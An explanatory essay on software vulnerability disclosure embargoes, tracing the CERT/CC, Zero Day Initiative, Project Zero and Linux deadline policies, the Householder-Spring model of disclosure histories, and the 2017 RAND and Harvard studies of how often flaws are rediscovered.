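# Vulnerability disclosure embargoes as a model of time-limited delay

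## What a disclosure embargo is and what it is meant to achieve

A disclosure embargo is an agreement to keep a newly found software flaw secret for a limited time while it is repaired. The person who finds the flaw tells those who can repair it, and the details are made public on an agreed date or at a deadline. The aim is to make a repair available before attackers learn about the flaw. Embargoes usually last from one week to four months.

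AI developers use a related kind of delay called staged release. They give a few users access to a model first and widen access later, partly so that others can prepare for what the model can do. The delay no longer serves that purpose once someone else offers the same ability, for example in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Security engineers have debated such delays for decades and have rules, dates and some numbers from that experience.

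### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds a security flaw, or vulnerability, in a free program that opens compressed files. Millions of people use the program, and several companies ship it inside their own products. The flaw lets an attacker build a file that makes the program run code hidden in it. The researcher writes a short piece of code, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real. The flaw is a zero-day because attackers can use it before users have a fix to install.

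A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker (the vendor) and says she will publish the details in 90 days. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The 90th day is the disclosure deadline, and she intends to keep to it whether or not a fix exists. Until the details come out, she and the vendor are under embargo.

The vendor's engineers take 30 days to reproduce the problem, write a fix (a patch) and test it. They then tell the other companies that ship the program, under the same embargo, so that everyone can release the patch on the same date, which they do on day 45.

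Users are still not safe, because anyone can now compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work back to the flaw. An exploit for a flaw that is already public or already fixed is called an n-day exploit, and it works on every machine that has not yet installed the fix. The time between the fix's release and its installation on a given machine is the patch gap. The share of affected machines that have the fix by a given day is patch uptake. If uptake is 60% on day 60, 40% of affected machines are still open to attack. On day 90 the researcher publishes her account, so that administrators can learn what to check and other programmers can learn which mistake to avoid.

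Now suppose that a stranger had independently found the same flaw on day 20, which is called rediscovery. For the 25 days until the release, the stranger could have attacked users who did not know they were at risk. The hidden exposure of an embargo is the expected number of embargo days on which an independent finder already knows the flaw and users do not. This average includes the many flaws that nobody else finds. The delay creates this exposure, which usually goes unnoticed.

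### The dispute over publicity

In the 1980s and 1990s, people who found flaws had no common rule for disclosing them. Many posted them publicly on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defines this practice, called full disclosure, as immediately sharing all information about an attack with the public. Its advocates held that publicity forces vendors to act. They argued that a vendor told of a flaw in private could put off fixing it, because the delay did it no harm until somebody attacked, and that attackers could find the flaw even if nobody published it.

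Vendors replied that publishing a full description of a flaw helps attackers who could never have found it themselves, before users can do anything about it. In Securosis' *Research Revisited*, an analyst similarly argues that obscurity does work in ordinary security, and that free tools such as Metasploit have made it much easier to turn a description into an attack. Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, concede that hiding how a system works may well slow attackers down, but they think it is a mistake to rely on it.

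The two camps' underlying disagreement was about how soon an attacker would find the flaw unaided and how soon a vendor would fix it without pressure. Nobody had good numbers for either. A fixed deadline was attractive because it limits the damage whichever side has guessed wrong.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which passes flaw reports between finders and vendors, adopted one in October 2000. It had not previously published flaws that lacked a fix, Information Security News reported that month, while some well-known bug hunters gave companies only a few hours' notice. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that CERT/CC would now publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch, to balance the public's need to know against vendors' need for time. (The policy left room for exceptions.)

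CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for publication and gives the reasons for it. A shorter deadline would be unrealistic because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. Permanent secrecy would fail too, because finders who see no prospect of publication often feel driven to publish on their own to coerce the vendor. The deadline also makes finders more willing to report privately, because they know the secrecy will end.

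Experience without a deadline partly supports this. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline* reports that when ZDI first set a limit, of six months, about 120 of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed, some after three years. ZDI later cut its limit from 180 days to 120, and in Zero Day Initiative's *new disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* its staff credit the cut with shortening vendors' time to fix. That is ZDI's reading of its own records, with no comparison group, but the earlier backlog shows that vendors can leave a privately reported flaw unfixed for years.

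### Five clocks

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allowed vendors 90 days for most of its history. Two shorter embargo limits come from Linux, the open-source operating system. One is set by the security team that handles reports about the kernel, the core of Linux, and is drawn from the kernel's developers. The other applies to linux-distros, a private mailing list where the companies and volunteer groups that package the kernel into distributions such as Ubuntu share unpublished flaws. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* gives the kernel team's rules, and a 2022 post on the oss-sec mailing list restates those of linux-distros.

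| Who sets the clock | Length | When it starts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First report | CERT/CC publishes, fix or no fix |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Once the vendor has responded | ZDI publishes a limited advisory with ways to reduce the risk |
| Project Zero | 90 days | Report to the vendor | Project Zero publishes the details |
| linux-distros | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | First post to the list | The reporter must publish at once on the public oss-security list |
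| Linux kernel security team | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | When a fix is ready | Developers release the fix |

Most of these deadlines have exceptions. CERT/CC publishes sooner when there is evidence of attacks and later when a repair means changing a technical standard. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows publication 15 business days after first contact if the vendor never answers, and gives vendors 30, 60 or 90 days to replace a faulty patch, depending on the danger. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

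CERT/CC, ZDI and Project Zero set long deadlines that give vendors time to write a fix and a reason to hurry. The Linux groups use shorter embargoes, mostly so that many distributors can ship a fix together. Kernel developers will hold back a finished fix only for the logistics of testing and large rollouts.

The kernel team and the linux-distros list both nominally allow seven days of secrecy, but the kernel team counts from when a fix is ready, while linux-distros counts from when the flaw is posted to the list. If a kernel flaw takes 20 days to fix and the finder tells only the kernel team, the seven days begin on day 20 and the fix comes out by day 27. If the finder also posts to linux-distros on day 0, that list's rules require publication by day 7, or day 14 at the latest, before a fix exists. The kernel team therefore urges finders not to contact linux-distros until the kernel's maintainers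 have accepted a fix.

The linux-distros limit is deliberately short. In 2012 the list's administrator at Openwall, the project that hosts it, withdrew an idea to extend the maximum from 14 days to as many as 19 and proposed 7 to 11 instead (Openwall, 2012). Distributors had recently handled several flaws within a week, and the administrator felt obliged to propose the shortest workable maximum.

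### Counting the ways a disclosure can go

Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring, of the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC, devised a way to judge whether all this coordination achieves anything. They published it in a 2021 report and again in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2022). They reduce the life of a flaw to six events:

- V: the vendor is aware of the flaw
- F: a fix is ready
- D: users have deployed the fix
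- P: the public is aware of the flaw
- X: an exploit is public
- A: someone has observed attacks

CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines the last two strictly. An exploit is public only when outsiders have enough detail to reproduce it. Attacks count only when there is evidence of them, so the data leave out any that go unnoticed.

Six events can occur in 720 different orders. A vendor must know of a flaw (V) before it can have a fix ready (F), and the fix must be ready before anyone can deploy it (D), which leaves 120 orders. Householder and Spring also assume that the vendor learns of a flaw before the public does or immediately after, and that a public exploit makes the flaw itself public at once. These assumptions leave 70 orders, or "histories", which CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists in full.

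Success means getting 12 pairs of events in the right order, which CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists with reasons. Nine pairs put a defender's step (vendor awareness V, fix readiness F or fix deployment D) ahead of a danger (public awareness P, a public exploit X or attacks A). Two more put public awareness ahead of exploits and attacks, because many users install a fix only after hearing that they need it. The twelfth puts a public exploit ahead of attacks, because attackers have a bigger advantage when they use a method nobody else has seen, though Householder and Spring do not recommend publishing exploits. The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, has all 12 pairs in order, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, has none.

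An embargo is meant to make a fix available (F) before the vulnerability becomes public (P). Getting the fix installed (D) before P as well is realistic mainly for vendors that run the software themselves, as with a web service, and can install the fix without telling anyone. Owners of other software normally have to hear about a fix before they can install it, so the patch gap begins when the secrecy ends.

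Events would sometimes happen in a good order by chance, and Householder and Spring subtract these cases before giving defenders any credit. They assume that every possible next event is equally likely at each point. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* gives the results. V, P and X are equally likely to be the first of the three to happen, and either P or X makes the flaw public, so the vendor hears before the public one time in three. F then has a one-in-three chance of coming before both P and X, so a fix is ready before the public knows one time in nine, or 11%. D then has the same chance, so deployment comes before public awareness one time in 27, or 3.7%. Under the same assumption, a fix is ready before attacks 37.5% of the time.

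Skill is then the share of the remaining distance that defenders cover:

$$\alpha = \frac{f_{\text{observed}} - f_{\text{luck}}}{1 - f_{\text{luck}}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than luck, and 1 is success every time. The main test, in CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild*, covers the 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew in 2,610 cases (96.9%) and before anyone observed attacks in 2,655 (98.6%). By the formula that is a skill of about 0.965 and 0.977. (CERT/CC prints 0.969 and 0.986 as the overall scores, but those are the raw shares. Nothing much turns on the difference.)

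These scores are high, but the comparison overstates defenders' success. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* acknowledges that the equal-chances baseline cannot be tested, and for attacks the baseline is probably far too pessimistic. The paper cites Cyentia Institute research which found that only 5% of catalogued flaws were both present in organisations and known to be exploited. For most flaws, the fix counts as coming before an attack because no attack ever happens. The data also combine flaws that outsiders reported under embargo with flaws that a vendor found itself, which are easy to keep secret. The Microsoft figures do establish that a large vendor can routinely finish a fix before the flaw becomes public. They do not show how long the secrecy lasted, because the model records only the order of events, so a fix that comes an hour before an attack counts the same as one that comes three months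 before.

### How an embargo ends early

A leak happens when embargoed information reaches people who were not meant to have it. The risk grows with the number of recipients, and a recipient can cause a leak without malice. *vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho.blog, 2026) describes a pattern in which a vendor hears of a shared flaw and quickly commits its own fix in public while the other vendors are still working on theirs. Telling fewer people reduces the risk but leaves some vendors unprepared.

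Secrecy cannot prevent rediscovery, because the second finder discovers the flaw independently. Only a shorter embargo reduces this risk. People could only guess how often rediscovery happens until two studies measured it in 2017. Silvanovich now cites the growing chance that attackers will find a flaw during the embargo as a reason to shorten Project Zero's disclosure deadline.

The remaining route is for an attacker to infer the flaw from a public fix, without a leak or an independent discovery. Linux is especially open to this because its developers work in public. Solar Designer (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, described the resulting dispute between kernel maintainers and the linux-distros administrators. The maintainers usually post a fix publicly without marking it as a security fix, and expect its importance to go unnoticed for a while. The administrators treat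 a flaw as public as soon as its fix is, and want an announcement the same day.

Jason Donenfeld, a kernel developer, agreed with the administrators on the main point. He argued that attackers read the log of code changes, so delaying the announcement after the fix is out only helps vendors manage their publicity. Cascardo (2022), a linux-distros member at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed that the flaw's significance should be announced with the fix, but thought the reasons for delay went beyond publicity. Distributors need time to test, and they cannot rush out hundreds of changes to hide the important one. Releasing that change alone, even without comment, would draw attention to it.

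Silvanovich's 2026 announcement goes further than either of them. Because language models can help attackers study patches, she treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that assumption, an embargo stops being useful on the day the fix appears, whatever date the parties have agreed for publishing the details.

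## Google Project Zero's fixed deadline

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's security researchers reported flaws privately and let each vendor decide when the details became public. Project Zero (2019) says that many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. NSS Labs, a firm outside Google, reported similar delays in *The Known Unknowns* (2013). Between 2010 and 2012, flaws stayed private for an average of 151 days before the vendor released a patch.

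Google started Project Zero in 2014 with a 90-day disclosure deadline, counted from the report to the vendor. Google (2015) called this a middle-of-the-road choice, at a time when CERT/CC allowed 45 days and ZDI 120. The reason for a deadline was rediscovery, the possibility that attackers find the same flaw independently. Google argued that attackers invest far more in looking for flaws than defenders do, and often already know of the ones its researchers find in prominent software. Project Zero has repeatedly found attackers already using a flaw it had just discovered.

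### How the rule changed

The deadline is still 90 days, but the team has repeatedly revised when it publishes the details of a flaw that the vendor has already fixed, and what happens when a fix is a few days late. The table applies each version of the rule to three hypothetical flaws, which the vendor fixes on day 20, day 85 and day 100. The vendor promised the day 100 fix in advance. Each cell gives the day Project Zero publishes the details.

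| Rule in force | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 85 | Fix on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Day 20 | Day 85 | Day 90 |
| From February 2015 | Day 20 | Day 85 | Day 100 |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| April 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 115 | Day 120 |
| From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| From 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| From 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

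(The first two rows are approximate, because until 2020 individual researchers had some discretion over when a fixed flaw became public.)

On 11 January 2015, Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft had planned to release the patch, and less than two weeks later it did the same to Apple. *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) quotes Chris Betz of Microsoft, who complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". In February, after this dispute, Google changed its policy for the first time. It added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to a release date within it, and stopped letting deadlines expire on weekends and US holidays. In *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, Grooten (2015) thought these were reasonable concessions that left the main message to vendors intact.

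The rule still gave vendors a reason not to work quickly, because the details came out soon after the fix and left users no quiet period in which to install the patch. Willis (2020) announced a one-year trial in which Project Zero would wait the full 90 days regardless of when the flaw was fixed, so if a vendor finished on day 20, its users would have 70 days to install the patch. Willis also wanted more thorough patches, because vendors had too often blocked one route to a flaw without fixing its cause, which let attackers revive an old exploit with small changes. The fixed date also addressed complaints from vendors that they could not predict when a researcher would treat a flaw as fixed.

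A year later, Willis (2021) reported that the policy had not significantly changed how quickly vendors developed patches, and vendors still worried about publication before most users had installed them. Project Zero therefore moved to "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and delayed publication of the details until 30 days after its release. Willis conceded that this was a slight step backwards for defenders, who use the details to judge their risk, test patches and look for related flaws. The team meant to start with a rule that most vendors could meet and then tighten it. Willis thought the team would probably move to "84+28" in 2022, because deadlines in multiples of seven days would rarely fall on a weekend. The team did not make that change, and 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

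In July 2025 the team began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting each flaw, naming the vendor and product and giving the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis explained that Project Zero had begun to study components such as chipsets and their drivers, and that companies building products on these components may take a long time to adopt a supplier's fix. With early notice, those companies know to watch for one. Willis said the notice would not help attackers because it contains no technical details, but accepted that it would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products no other company builds on.

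In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but feared needless panic, because the notices don't indicate how severe a flaw is. He also pointed out that Google is not neutral, since it gains when its researchers reduce confidence in a competitor's product. One reader replied that half of the flaws then listed under the new rule were in Google's own products. Project Zero does apply the same deadlines to Google, and normally keeps its reports from the rest of the company until publication. Equal deadlines prevent favouritism over timing, but which products get examined depends almost entirely on what individual researchers choose to work on, according to Schoen (2022).

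### The November 2026 policy

The policy that Silvanovich announced on 13 November 2026 is the simplest so far. Under "Full X", as Project Zero calls it, the team publishes the details X days after the report, and X decreases on the dates in the table above. The policy drops both the 30 days for installation and the grace period. The team will still track whether a flaw has a fix and will tell the public if it doesn't, but this no longer affects the publication date.

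Part of the reason is workload. Language models now let Project Zero find several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and the old rules required negotiating over many of them. Deciding whether a vendor has fixed a flaw can take several rounds of messages, especially when the code runs on the vendor's own machines or the vendor has switched off a feature instead of patching it. A fixed date lets both sides automate the process.

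The deadline has exceptions. A separate Google policy sets a 7-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and it will publish early if the vendor asks. It may also make other exceptions in rare cases, as it did for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

Silvanovich begins her argument for the shorter deadlines with the growing risk of rediscovery. She attributes the growth to language models but gives no figure for the risk. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

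Because she treats a patch as exploitable from the day it appears, she also sees no point in a waiting period after it, which can give users a false sense of secrecy. Demonstrations in which models built exploits from public fixes within hours support her view. Public records of real attacks don't yet support it, since Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened. Her own rule also doesn't quite fit her argument. A vendor that fixes a flaw on day 20 this winter will still get 70 days of silence about a flaw that, by her reasoning, attackers can already find in the patch. In that case the silence helps only by keeping the process simple, and it will get shorter as X does.

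Silvanovich's last argument is that a flaw's severity should not change its deadline. Vendors usually fix dangerous flaws first, and some would like later deadlines for minor ones. She replies that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not whether attackers find it. That seems too strong, because attackers presumably search hardest where the reward is greatest. Still, Project Zero only reports flaws of substantial severity, so the remaining differences may not justify different deadlines.

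Vendors raised three objections when Project Zero consulted them, and these are why the deadline shrinks in steps:

- An immediate cut would hand attackers unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes.
- Vendors would rush to fix whatever Project Zero had reported, ahead of more severe flaws from people who set no deadline.
- Vendors that couldn't possibly meet a deadline might accept failure and stop trying.

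The first objection is stronger than it used to be. Project Zero has long maintained that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. A typical report covers only one part of a working attack, and anyone with the skill and money to build the rest could usually find other flaws anyway. If language models have made building the rest cheap and easy, as Silvanovich believes, publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than it was in 2014.

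Publication before a fix will probably also become more common. Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and missed the deadline altogether for 60. Without a grace period, the same fix times would have left 298 flaws public and unfixed on day 90, or about 15% instead of 3%. Vendors may fix flaws faster now that the two-week grace period is gone, as the team hopes.

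### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

The best test comes from ZDI, which had no deadline until it announced a six-month one on 4 August 2010. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared two groups of flaws. ZDI reported the 56 flaws in the earlier group at least six months before the announcement, so vendors had at least six months to fix them before learning of any deadline. It reported the 81 flaws in the later group in the 87 days after the announcement.

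In the earlier group, 52% of flaws took longer than six months, compared with 26% in the later group. The median fell from 190 days to 118. If the deadline had made no difference, a gap that large would appear about once in 800 samples. The drawback was that ZDI published 12 of the 81 later flaws without a patch, compared with 1 of the 56 earlier ones.

This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Google and the security company Rapid7 also announced deadlines that year, so vendors may have been responding to all of them. That would still be an effect of deadlines, but ZDI's contribution would be smaller. A year later, ZDI had published 29 advisories for unpatched flaws, and HD Moore of Rapid7, the chief architect of Metasploit, told Dark Reading's *Zero Day Initiative* that the world hadn't ended.

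Other evidence concerns actual publicity rather than the threat of it. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang collected records from 2001 to 2003 of flaws that were public before a patch existed and flaws that only the vendor knew about. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses these records. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch the public flaws, possibly because finders tend to report dangerous flaws privately and vendors deal with those first. The post then uses a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the rate at which patches appear, and concludes that private reporting made patches take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a better-fitting version of the model.

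The 35% looks like a misreading. In a Cox model of this kind, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner. The same output has positive coefficients for severe flaws and open-source projects and a negative one for small vendors, which makes sense only if positive means faster. So the 35% appears to be a higher rate of patching for privately reported flaws. Even that isn't stable, because at average severity the coefficients imply faster patches for private reports in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The model also fits poorly (its R² is 0.15), so it is weak evidence in either direction.

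Project Zero's own figures are more recent. Between 2019 and 2021 it reported 376 flaws under the 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 351 of them by February 2022. They declined to fix 14, and 11 were still open. Schoen breaks down 346 of the fixed flaws by vendor:

| Vendor | Flaws | Average days to fix | Fixed by day 90 | Missed deadline and grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% | 5% |
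| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% | 5% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% | 2% |
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% | 4% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% | 0% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% | 0% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% | 0% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% | 57% |
| Others | 55 | 44 | 87% | 7% |
| All | 346 | 61 | 84% | 5% |

The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Schoen's summary mentions about 80 days "3 years ago", which must refer to an earlier year or a different sample. Schoen suspects that deadlines have become normal and vendors have learned to work with them.

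The trend is weaker than it looks. Part of the drop between 2019 and 2020 occurred because Apple and Microsoft, both slow, went from 54% of the reports to 36%, which may also be why Willis saw no significant shift at the time. If each vendor's share of reports is held at its 2019 level, the average still falls, to about 53 days in 2021. But two thirds of that fall comes from vendors in the "others" group, and Schoen acknowledges that their improvement may only reflect a change in what the team was studying. Microsoft's average fell from 85 days to 76, while Google's rose from 49 to 53.

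There is also no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Schoen notes that Project Zero's reports may get unusually quick treatment because publication is a real threat and the team is a trusted source. Project Zero understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, which is the vendors' second objection to the 2026 policy. Some of the speed may therefore come at the expense of flaws that other people reported.

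Vendors seem to work towards whatever deadline they are given. ZDI has allowed 120 days for about a decade, and Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. ZDI's earlier cut from 180 days also supports this. Gorenc (2020), in *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*, says that vendors' response time fell from more than 180 days to less than 120 over the years, while ZDI published unpatched flaws at about the same rate. This is again ZDI's own account, but it is the closest thing to evidence that shortening an existing deadline works.

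Nobody has tested a 30-day limit on this scale. In Schoen's figures, which are five years old, only Linux averaged less than 30 days to fix a bug, while Apple, Microsoft, Adobe, Samsung and Oracle all averaged more than 60. For Chrome, Google's browser, Lbath and colleagues put the 2026 median at 36 to 45 days for outside reports, but only 16 to 26 days for reports that credit an AI system with the find.

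Schoen's data on web browsers suggest that more frequent releases could shorten the delay, most of which came after a fix was written. Because the browsers' code is open, the data show both when a fix became public and when users could get it. Chrome took an average of 5 days to write and post a fix and another 25 to release it. WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, took 12 days and then 61. Across Chrome, WebKit and Firefox, the fix was public for 37 of the 46 days between report and release, so attackers who followed the code could see the flaw before users could install the fix. Project Zero regards a public fix as usually equivalent to disclosure.

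## Two 2017 studies of how often a flaw is found twice

The more often flaws are rediscovered, the more the risk of rediscovery justifies a disclosure deadline. Two studies published within months of each other in 2017 measured how often this happens, and their figures for a 90-day period differed by more than a factor of ten. Earlier estimates were few and rough, and most came from research on other questions.

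### Whether to look for flaws at all

The question arose in an earlier dispute. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that people who hunt for flaws reduce the total damage from break-ins. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and reports it. The vendor's fix alerts attackers, who break into machines during the patch gap. Call the cost of those break-ins $C_{\text{pub}}$. If she keeps quiet instead, there is no damage unless someone else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumed the worst, that any second finder is an attacker, who uses the flaw privately for a while at a cost of $C_{\text{priv}}$. The flaw then becomes public and the first cost follows anyway. If $p$ is the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw pays only when

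$$p\,(C_{\text{priv}} + C_{\text{pub}}) > C_{\text{pub}}$$

Private attacks would have to do more than 11 times as much damage as public ones if $p$ is 8%, but only one and a half times as much if $p$ is 40%. Rescorla thought that private attacks usually do less damage, because few attackers know of the flaw and a watchful administrator soon catches one of them.

Rescorla estimated $p$ indirectly. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, new discoveries in a program should become rarer as it ages. He found no clear decline among 1,391 flaws from a US government index, except among those introduced in 1999. He concluded that the supply is so large that two people will rarely find the same flaw. A reader objected on a mailing list that the bugs he found were very often ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question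 that had not received enough study.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used Microsoft's security bulletins to count flaws found more than once. Microsoft sometimes thanks more than one person in a bulletin for reporting a flaw. Between 2002 and 2004 it named a reporter for 182 flaws, and Ozment could confirm that at least two people had independently reported 14 of them (7.7%). The reports reached Microsoft nine days apart in one case and more than two years apart in another. The true share was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have thanked every later reporter and people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out.

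Ozment also explained why a large supply of flaws does not rule out rediscovery. In Rescorla's model, every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, but people use the same tools and look in the same places. When someone discovers a new type of mistake or a neglected kind of software, many people start searching for the same thing at once. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images.

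Ozment's 7.7% showed that rediscovery happens, but it did not settle the dispute because it covers only the months when Microsoft was preparing patches. Rescorla was comparing disclosure with permanent silence, so his $p$ covers the whole life of the software.

### A private stockpile

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) could follow flaws for much longer. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, which obtained the records of a group that finds flaws and builds exploits for private use. The report uses the pseudonym BUSBY for the group. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The group withheld another 20 to 30 as too sensitive to share.

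Three analysts took the date of each discovery from the group's files. They spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching public databases and mailing lists for signs that an outsider had found and published it. By March 2016 outsiders had published 75 of the 207 flaws, and the group had published eight. Another 66 were still unknown to the public, and 13 more were in products that no longer received updates. Programmers had removed 21 by accident while rewriting code, and the analysts could not determine the status of the remaining 24.

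The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before an outsider published its flaw. That figure comes from the 127 exploits with usable dates and is partly an extrapolation, since about half of them were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart estimated how long those would last with a model that assumes a constant chance of discovery. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5. No type of flaw or software lasted measurably longer than the rest, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

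For the rate of rediscovery, Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into windows of equal length. At the end of each window they counted the exploits whose flaws outsiders had published, then removed them from the stockpile. The result for each length is the median window:

| Length of window | Share found and published by others |
|---|---|
| 14 years | about 40% |
| 365 days | 5.76% |
| 90 days | 0.87% |
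| 30 days | 0% |
| 1 day | 0% |

The figures for short windows are misleadingly low because they are medians. Most 30-day windows contained no discoveries, so the median is zero even though outsiders found flaws in some of them. The 90-day median has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the standard deviation across those windows is 5.3 percentage points, six times the median. Someone planning an embargo needs the average rather than the median, which describes a typical quarter.

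The report's estimate that exploits last 6.9 years on average implies a higher rate than 5.7% a year. If the chance of discovery is constant, outsiders find about 13.5% of exploits in a year and 3.5% in 90 days. Part of the gap arises because the 127 exploits exclude those with an uncertain status and those that disappeared when code was rewritten, which makes discoveries a larger share of the total. Even so, 5.7% a year is probably a low estimate for this stockpile.

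### Duplicate bug reports

The Harvard study *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records of reported flaws. When someone reports a flaw the maker already knows about, staff mark the report as a duplicate. The study measured the share of flaws with at least one duplicate from a different finder. It covered only serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser and Android phone software, Mozilla's Firefox browser, and OpenSSL, a library that much of the web uses for encryption.

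| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are from October 2017 and replaced a version published that July, which covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. Within weeks, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes. One was relying on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database. Google's ClusterFuzz system feeds random data to Chrome until it crashes, then files bug reports automatically. Many of the "duplicates" were the same flaw reported twice by ClusterFuzz or by one person. For the October version, the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by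 hand, limited the sample to the release that ordinary users run, and required two different finders for each rediscovery. They also filtered the Firefox records more strictly, which cut the Firefox rate from 17.1% to 14%.

The other mistake concerned the US National Security Agency (NSA). The July abstract suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government was keeping secret and other people had rediscovered. Herr and Schneier withdrew this claim because nobody outside the agencies knows what kinds of flaws they keep.

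The timing figures changed too. In July, Herr and colleagues gave Android's rate as 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 and more than 21% within 120, and Chrome's as 12.57% within 60 days. The October version uses different intervals:

| Time since first report | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| Three months | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Six months | – | 21.6% |
| One year | 10.2% | 21.9% |

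Android's 13.9% rediscovery rate appears in both versions, but the October version gives it at one month and the other at 60 days. Google supplied the Android dates only by month, which may explain the discrepancy. The difference matters because Herr and colleagues stress that more than 60% of rediscovery happens in the first month. The Chrome data, which record exact days, support this claim, but the Android data support it only if the one-month label is right.

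These are also not true yearly rates, even though the study compares them with RAND's 5.76% a year. Duplicates can appear only until the fix comes out, because people have little reason to report the flaw after that. If a vendor fixes a flaw in three weeks and nobody reports a duplicate in that time, the flaw counts as never rediscovered. The curves may therefore level off partly because vendors have fixed most of the flaws, and the rate for flaws that stay open could be higher than the rates in the table. One person connected with OpenSSL told the researchers that open-source projects may take as little as seven days to release a patch.

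### Why the two results differ

Herr and colleagues disputed that the rate could be below 1% within 90 days. The median explains some of the gap, but the two studies also examined different flaws. BUSBY kept flaws that its experts could turn into reliable attacks, and often found them by reading code closely. Ablon and Bogart suggest that public bug hunters look for different kinds of flaws and rely more on automated testing, so the two groups rarely find the same ones. The Harvard sample includes any flaw that a maker rated as serious, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

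The number of people searching for flaws probably also affects the rediscovery rate. Google pays outsiders for flaws in Chrome and Android, and many people look for them. Chrome's rediscovery rate was close to zero in 2009, its first full year, when few people were studying the browser. OpenSSL's 3.5% is weak evidence for the same effect because its records are poor. They list only one of the two teams that found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014. The number of searchers can't explain everything, since many of BUSBY's flaws were in Microsoft products, which also attract plenty of attention.

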